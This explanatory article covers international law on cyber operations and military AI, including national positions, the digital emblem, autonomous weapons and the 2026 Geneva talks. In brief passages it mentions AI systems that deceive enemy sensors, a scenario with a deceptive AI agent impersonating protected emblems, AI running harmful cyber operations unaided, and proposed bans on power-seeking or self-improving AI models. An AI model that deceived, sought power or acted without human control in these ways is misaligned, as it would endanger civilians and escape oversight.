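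The Toolkit also collects more than 80 real incidents and the national positions. The Czech Republic (2024) named it among the academic projects reflected in its own position, which took several years of consultation within the government. This shows that officials use the Toolkit, although the Czech government was always likely to use it because its cyber agency is a partner in the project.

Mačák then turned to helping governments write such documents. He, Talita Dias of the Partnership on AI and Ágnes Kasper, the CCDCOE's head of law, wrote a 176-page guide, working with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries and using a £75,000 grant from a British research council, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. According to CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, officials from 46 states contributed at regional roundtables,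 including one in Addis Ababa. The guide is for governments writing a first position as well as those revising an existing one.

The guide assumes that states lose out by staying silent. In a text published by the Council of Europe, Kasper contrasts "lawmakers" with "lawtakers", who live with rules that others have shaped. An article from the Estonian e-Governance Academy, featuring Kasper and the lawyer Liis Vihul, advises ministries with few specialists to begin with the questions most relevant to their country, publish on time and leave the rest for later. A short position takes much less work than a treatise on all of international law, though it may leave out the very questions that other governments most need answered.

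### What a national position is worth

By October 2026, 37 states had published a position. Lawyers disagree about how much these documents count. Mačák studied this question in the *European Journal of International Law*, engaging with representatives of almost 50 countries for the study. *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future* (Maddern, 2026) reports his view that the documents are "more than mere expressions of policy" because they contain legal reasoning. They can help to interpret treaties and identify custom, but their exact weight is uncertain.

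Anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later practice if it establishes that they agree on what the treaty means. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, so about three dozen statements by states cannot show that all of them agree, especially where the statements conflict, as they do on civilian data. The statements may still support one reading over another.

In customary international law, a national position is good evidence of what the state believes the law to be. It is less clear whether it also counts as state practice or is only a statement about practice. Delerue (2025), in *States’ Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, gives an example of the effect such statements can have, even when they come from a small state. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a victim state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. In 2019 Estonia publicly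 argued that other states should be able to take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. Its plea and later national positions revived interest in an old dispute in general international law.

A state's failure to object can count as acceptance of a customary rule, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. It is unclear whether a document on the Danish foreign ministry's website calls for a reply from the 150 or so governments that have published nothing. A state that has published a position can use it to explain how others should read its views. Mačák points out that a state without one has no such way to explain its silence.

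He suggests that governments state in their positions what legal significance they intend those positions to have, and discuss the matter in regional and global forums. The International Law Commission could study the question, or the International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion on it. States that do not want to publish a position would need other ways to take part, or they risk losing much of their influence over the law.

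The first remedy takes very little effort, but a government can use it to preserve ambiguity by declaring that its statement is policy and has no legal effect. An advisory opinion would carry more authority, and the UN General Assembly could request one by majority vote. However, a broad question might produce an answer too general to help, and a narrow one would expose disagreements that many governments prefer not to address.

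### Ambiguity, a treaty and the missing states

Some governments do not want the clarity that Mačák offers because, as Vihul has observed, ambiguity leaves them flexible. The United States and the Soviet Union resisted binding rules in the early years of space flight for the same reason. Mačák replies that only two states could then act in space, whereas cyberspace is full of companies, criminals and rival powers who benefit from the same uncertainty. This may persuade a government that mostly suffers attacks, but one that expects to gain more from its own operations than it loses to others' can sensibly remain vague.

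Russia, Iran and their allies want a new treaty. Many other states see no use for one, including Austria, whose view appears in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)*. The United States rejected the Russian and Chinese code of conduct, objecting that the text would legitimize repression. A supporter of a treaty can answer that every state may take part in drafting one and that it binds only those that ratify it, while a customary rule can bind a government that merely failed to object. Mačák accepts treaties, and his 2017 plan ends with them. He disagrees with Moscow mainly about order, because he wants states to say how the present law applies before they negotiate additions to it.

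The complaint that a few rich states are defining the law is harder for him to answer, because his own figures support it. Most of the 37 states are in the global North. According to ComplexDiscovery, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published individual positions by early 2026, so one military alliance accounts for nearly half of the total. Khotcholava (2026) argues for widening the group in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, published by the UN disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which also helps states develop positions. The African Union adopted a common position in 2024, so its members have expressed a shared view that a count of national documents leaves out.

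Mačák's roundtables and Handbook address the imbalance, although the money and institutions behind them were largely European and Japanese. His work on the legal weight of national positions could make the imbalance worse in the meantime. If courts and governments start giving these positions more weight while most states have none, the 37 states that have them will gain influence at the expense of the rest. More states would need to take part first, or at least at the same time.

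### The Red Cross resolution and the UN report

States have also tried to say together what the law is. On 31 October 2024, governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies adopted *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024) without a vote. It was the first resolution on digital activities in war from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Gisel and Rodenhäuser (2025), ICRC lawyers, summarize its main points. The participants affirmed that IHL protects civilians against risks from digital activities. They called on belligerents to respect medical services and humanitarian work online, and to protect infrastructure that serves several countries, such as undersea cables. They also acknowledged that states hold diverse views on how IHL applies.

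Mačák wrote about the resolution on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He called it unprecedented and subtitled his critical appraisal "Ambitions and Limitations". One clear limit is that the resolution acknowledges diverse views, so a government that thinks civilian data is not an object could accept the whole text without changing its mind. Rodenhauser, in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, likewise calls the resolution a landmark but only a first step. The resolution is also not binding.

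The UN's open-ended working group on digital security had seemed a natural place for states to say what the law is. According to UNIDIR (2026), the group discussed international law separately from the voluntary norms and concentrated on how the law applies, which is roughly what Mačák had wanted in 2017. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after five years, and Mačák titled his response "A Missed Opportunity".

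Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation that followed the talks, also concluded that the group had missed its chance to build on earlier progress. It describes international law as arguably the most divisive issue of the process. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that negotiators cut both the reference to the Red Cross resolution and language that states had already agreed on.

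The group also dropped a plan for a permanent working party on international law. DGAP (2025), the German Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the chair removed the plan to accommodate the United States, which feared that Russia and a few partners would use the working party to propose a convention. Digital Watch recorded that African and Arab delegations were disappointed because they wanted clarity on sovereignty and non-interference. Because the United States feared a treaty, states lost the main forum where they could have worked out what the existing law means, and those with the fewest published positions lost the most.

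The successor body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists international law as one item on the third day, alongside a session for outside organisations and the start of talks on confidence-building. States can still read out their positions there, but they have little time to compare them.

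### The digital emblem

An intruder in a hospital's network may see only a server, with nothing like the red cross that a pilot can see on the hospital's roof. Since 2022 the ICRC has studied a digital emblem, a signal that would identify the computers and data of medical services and of certain humanitarian operations. The designs under study would attach the emblem to a file, an internet domain name or the system's network traffic, with a digital signature to show that a recognised authority had approved it. An operator, or the malware itself, could check for the emblem before doing any damage. Attackers would not check if doing so revealed who they were, so the emblem has to be readable without identifying the reader.

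Criminals could also use the marker to find hospitals to extort, and an army could put it on a military server. IHL already forbids the army's misuse because it prohibits misuse of the protected emblems, and the Toolkit's scenario on the deceptive AI agent applies those rules to digital impersonation. The duty to respect medical facilities also covers their computers. States need only say that these existing rules apply to digital technology.

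Interpreting the law cannot create the emblem itself. Programmers in rival armies have to look for the same emblem, so somebody must write a common technical standard, and states must recognise the emblem for it to have the legal standing of the red cross. States did something similar in a technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which provides for flashing blue lights and radio signals to identify medical aircraft. They could amend that annex, write a new protocol or accept the emblem by separate agreements.

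In the 2024 resolution, states only encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem's purpose and feasibility and to study the legal routes. Weeks later, an alliance of nearly 160 technology companies pledged to champion the emblem, but in 2026 it was still a proposal. Mačák worked at the ICRC when the study began, but he has no documented role in the project. The project fairly closely follows the path he described in 2017, in which a non-state body develops a proposal for governments to accept or reject. Until governments accept the emblem, an attack on a marked hospital server is unlawful because the server belongs to a hospital, and the marker only adds evidence that the attacker knew this.

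## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Mačák has worked on military AI mainly as an editor. In his August 2025 introduction to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), a set of posts by lawyers and military officers, he surveyed how armies already use AI. Ukrainian drones use AI to identify targets and navigate, and Russia's Abzats system detects and disrupts the frequencies those drones use. Israel's Iron Dome detects, identifies and intercepts incoming threats without human intervention. Two other Israeli systems help people choose targets. Habsora suggests objects of military interest, and Lavender uses machine learning to flag suspected Hamas operatives from patterns in their daily lives.

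Mačák also describes dangers beyond the battlefield. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws in software, or let it conduct a harmful cyber operation by itself. He cites an ICRC warning that this makes indiscriminate damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation more likely. Convincing fake audio and video can incite violence or disrupt relief work. Humanitarian organisations also benefit from AI. In 2017 the UN refugee agency launched Project Jetson, a tool for forecasting forced displacement. Mačák sees risks to people's personal data and human rights even in humanitarian uses of AI.

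Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák published a second introduction, *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, in July 2026. They write that all the contributors share the premise that AI does not make existing international law obsolete but changes the conditions in which that law must work. This is close to Mačák's older argument that the law of war covers every kind of weapon. For instance, the duty to check a target before attacking it stays the same when software proposes targets faster than the staff can examine them, but it becomes much harder to carry out.

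The three editors ask whether lawyers can keep the existing rules effective through interpretation or whether states need new ones, and they leave the question open. Neither introduction takes a position on banning autonomous weapons. Mačák's cyber work doesn't show whether he supports a ban either, since he has argued both that existing law covers new weapons and that states should eventually write new treaties.

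Both sets of posts preview a book, *International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, which Mačák is editing with Nick Wobma and Maria Tolppa of the CCDCOE for Oxford University Press. In 2025 he announced that it would have 24 authors and four parts. "Foundations" sets out the current law, "Applications" covers uses such as detention and humanitarian aid, "Cyber" deals with AI in cyber operations, and "Compliance" covers how to keep these uses lawful. He expected the book to be published in 2026, but it was still forthcoming in July of that year.

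### What the contributors propose

According to Wobma and colleagues' summary, Gary Corn relies most on existing law. He writes about "fog-of-war machines", his term for AI systems that deceive enemy sensors. This deception may lead the enemy to attack the wrong target and kill civilians. Corn thinks existing IHL still governs it, provided armies apply the law carefully.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but conduct such reviews as national policy. In another contribution, *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) examine why AI makes these reviews harder.

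Suppose an army has a program that picks out armoured vehicles in drone footage. Its reviewers test the program, find few errors and approve it. Six months later the supplier retrains it on footage from another front, where farmers drive machines of a similar shape, so the version in use is no longer the one that was approved. Goussac and Liivoja ask when such a change makes a system new enough to need another review. Such a program is also harder to test than a shell. Reviewers may be unable to tell how it reaches its results, it may fail in conditions that its training data did not include, and an enemy may have tampered with that data. The supplier often holds the information that the reviewers need and may treat it as a trade secret.

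Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to specify the conditions in which an army may lawfully use a system, because a simple yes or no gives commanders too little information. They also see reviews as a way for states to reassure one another, since military AI has no international inspections like those for chemical weapons. Reviews can provide this reassurance only if governments disclose something about how they conduct them. Even in a perfect review, reviewers only apply existing law, so they cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require.

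In *Military AI and Common Article 1*, Roscini (2026) finds a wider duty in the first article of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. He interprets this as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take all reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations, from a system's design to its retirement. The army with the vehicle program would have to keep testing the program and teach its operators where it fails. Roscini also wants states to regulate the companies that build such systems, require compliance with IHL in procurement contracts and assess the risk of violations before allowing exports.

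This duty extends to both the retrained program and the company that retrained it. But "reasonable" is vague, and in practice each state will judge its own efforts. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also contain few of the rules on targeting, which are mostly in Additional Protocol I and customary law. A state that is not party to the Protocol could therefore dispute how much the duty adds to its obligations on targeting.

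Viveros Álvarez (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, in *Piercing the Veil*. She agrees that existing law applies to AI but argues that interpretation cannot close all the gaps. She thinks governments and companies have erased the line between civilian and military AI. The Starlink satellite network, which normally provides civilians with internet access, has carried Ukrainian military communications. Regulators still treat civilian and military AI separately. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the mandate of the UN's new scientific panel on AI is limited to the non-military domain.

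She proposes binding prohibitions that apply to civilian and military systems alike, lighter regulation for less dangerous uses, and a global body able to verify and enforce both. The prohibitions would cover fully autonomous weapons, decision-support systems without human oversight, mass surveillance, and AI models that seek power or improve themselves. Her case for addressing civilian and military AI together is persuasive, because a company may sell much the same model to a hospital and an army. But agreement on her proposal would be hard to achieve, since each additional prohibition gives some government another reason to refuse the whole package.

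### The ICRC's position

The ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021, while Mačák worked there. A biography from The London Conference places him in both the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit and its Commentaries Unit. The call states the ICRC's position and is not evidence of his own views.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It compares sensor data with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes when the two match. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The definition also covers weapons that contain no AI, such as landmines.

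The ICRC recommended that states:

1. prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
2. prohibit autonomous weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons;
3. restrict all others, through limits on their targets, on how long, how widely and in what situations they operate, and through human supervision that allows someone to intervene and switch them off.

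One suggested limit would allow these weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships. A power station that supplies an enemy radar would be off limits because it becomes a military objective only through its use, which a sensor can hardly detect. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC again calls for both prohibitions and for limits on the types of target. In August the ICRC (2026) followed with a working paper on what a treaty should contain.

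### Three systems under the ICRC's proposal

A missile-defence system such as Iron Dome is an autonomous weapon under this definition when it intercepts rockets without human intervention. Neither prohibition would normally cover it, because its behaviour is fairly predictable and it fires at rockets, not people. Rockets are also military objectives by nature. The ICRC reports that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against targets of this kind, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

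The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. This restriction still causes difficulty for systems that defend cities, because they fire interceptors above thousands of civilians. A treaty would have to specify whether the "situation" is the airspace or the streets below. Otherwise, it could hinder a weapon whose purpose is to save those civilians.

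The second prohibition would bar an army from sending a drone over a wooded front line for two hours to find and attack anyone carrying a rifle. Under existing law, the commander must make sure before launch that every strike the drone might make in those two hours would be lawful. That is very hard when the targets are people, because their legal protection can change in seconds. A soldier may drop his rifle and surrender, or lie wounded beside it. A civilian who took part in the fighting in the morning may have stopped by the afternoon and regained her protection.

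Existing law would probably forbid this mission in most places. But the army could argue that it was lawful if there was good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers were in the wood, and if the drone could reliably recognise surrender and injury. No existing rule expressly bans autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed ban would still apply, since it rests partly on an ethical objection to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. This ban would be new law, whereas the ICRC's first proposed prohibition mostly spells out current law. IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective.

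The proposal does not cover Lavender, an AI decision-support system that suggests targets while a person makes the formal decision. The ICRC's 2026 position paper expressly leaves such tools aside. Under the ordinary rules, an officer who approves a name must still do everything feasible to verify that the person is a lawful target, and he remains responsible if he relies on the software without checking.

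In practice, an officer who approves every name on a list adds little to the software's decision. Roscini warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. A weapons review may not catch this because, as Goussac and Liivoja note, the lawfulness of many AI systems depends less on their design than on the circumstances in which an army uses them. A mistake in the list could kill the same person as a mistake by the drone, but only the drone would be subject to the ban. Viveros Álvarez's prohibition would cover decision-support tools that nobody oversees, but Lavender's users could reply that an officer approves each name. It is harder to define how much checking an officer must do for the decision to be a real one.

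### Whether existing law is enough

The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The United Kingdom has also relied on existing law. There are good arguments for this view. The principle of distinction already forbids an army to release a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus, whether a person or a machine fires it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters of military AI also expect it to make attacks more accurate and improve compliance with IHL. If they are right, a ban written now could exclude a future weapon that harms fewer civilians than artillery does. Mačák's reply to Russia on cyber operations also supports these governments' position, because he denies that a new technology creates a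 legal vacuum.

The ICRC accepts that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons but says that it "does not provide all the answers". In its view, the rules on attacks presuppose that a human judges each attack in its context. If every government agreed, a treaty could state this explicitly and specify what it requires of a commander who launches a drone on a two-hour flight. If some governments think that careful programming satisfies the rules, they would be bound to require human judgment of each attack only if they accepted a new obligation.

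More than 100 states want new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. The ICRC adds that shared standards would spare developers costly redesigns, and that habits may become hard to reverse once armies have built and used these weapons. It points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before they came into wide use. That precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were an easier case because armies could give them up without losing much else, whereas autonomy is useful in almost any weapon, especially when the enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator.

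The case for a treaty is strongest for weapons that target people, where armies can dispute what existing law requires. It is weaker for missile defence, where armies already observe most of the limits that the ICRC wants.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In October 2026 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, contrasts this with a faster plan from seven countries, which calls for 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that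 favours a treaty.

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block them. At the review conference in Geneva, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and drafted a sentence under which the document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

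On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The work is to finish by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. It quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the decision a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, says the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations".

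States agreed to produce a text, which goes further than another round of discussion. But the mandate doesn't commit them to a prohibition or a treaty, and Russia or the United States can still block either. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which they negotiated outside the CCW, although Russia, China and the United States never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies, but not several of those most likely to use the weapons.

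In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, Liivoja describes broad treaty reform of IHL as unrealistic for now and says that the law must develop through operational guidance, national legislation and the legal views that states publish. Mačák has long asked governments to publish such views on cyber operations. States could also use them to specify how thoroughly an officer must check a name that Lavender flags, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not do.
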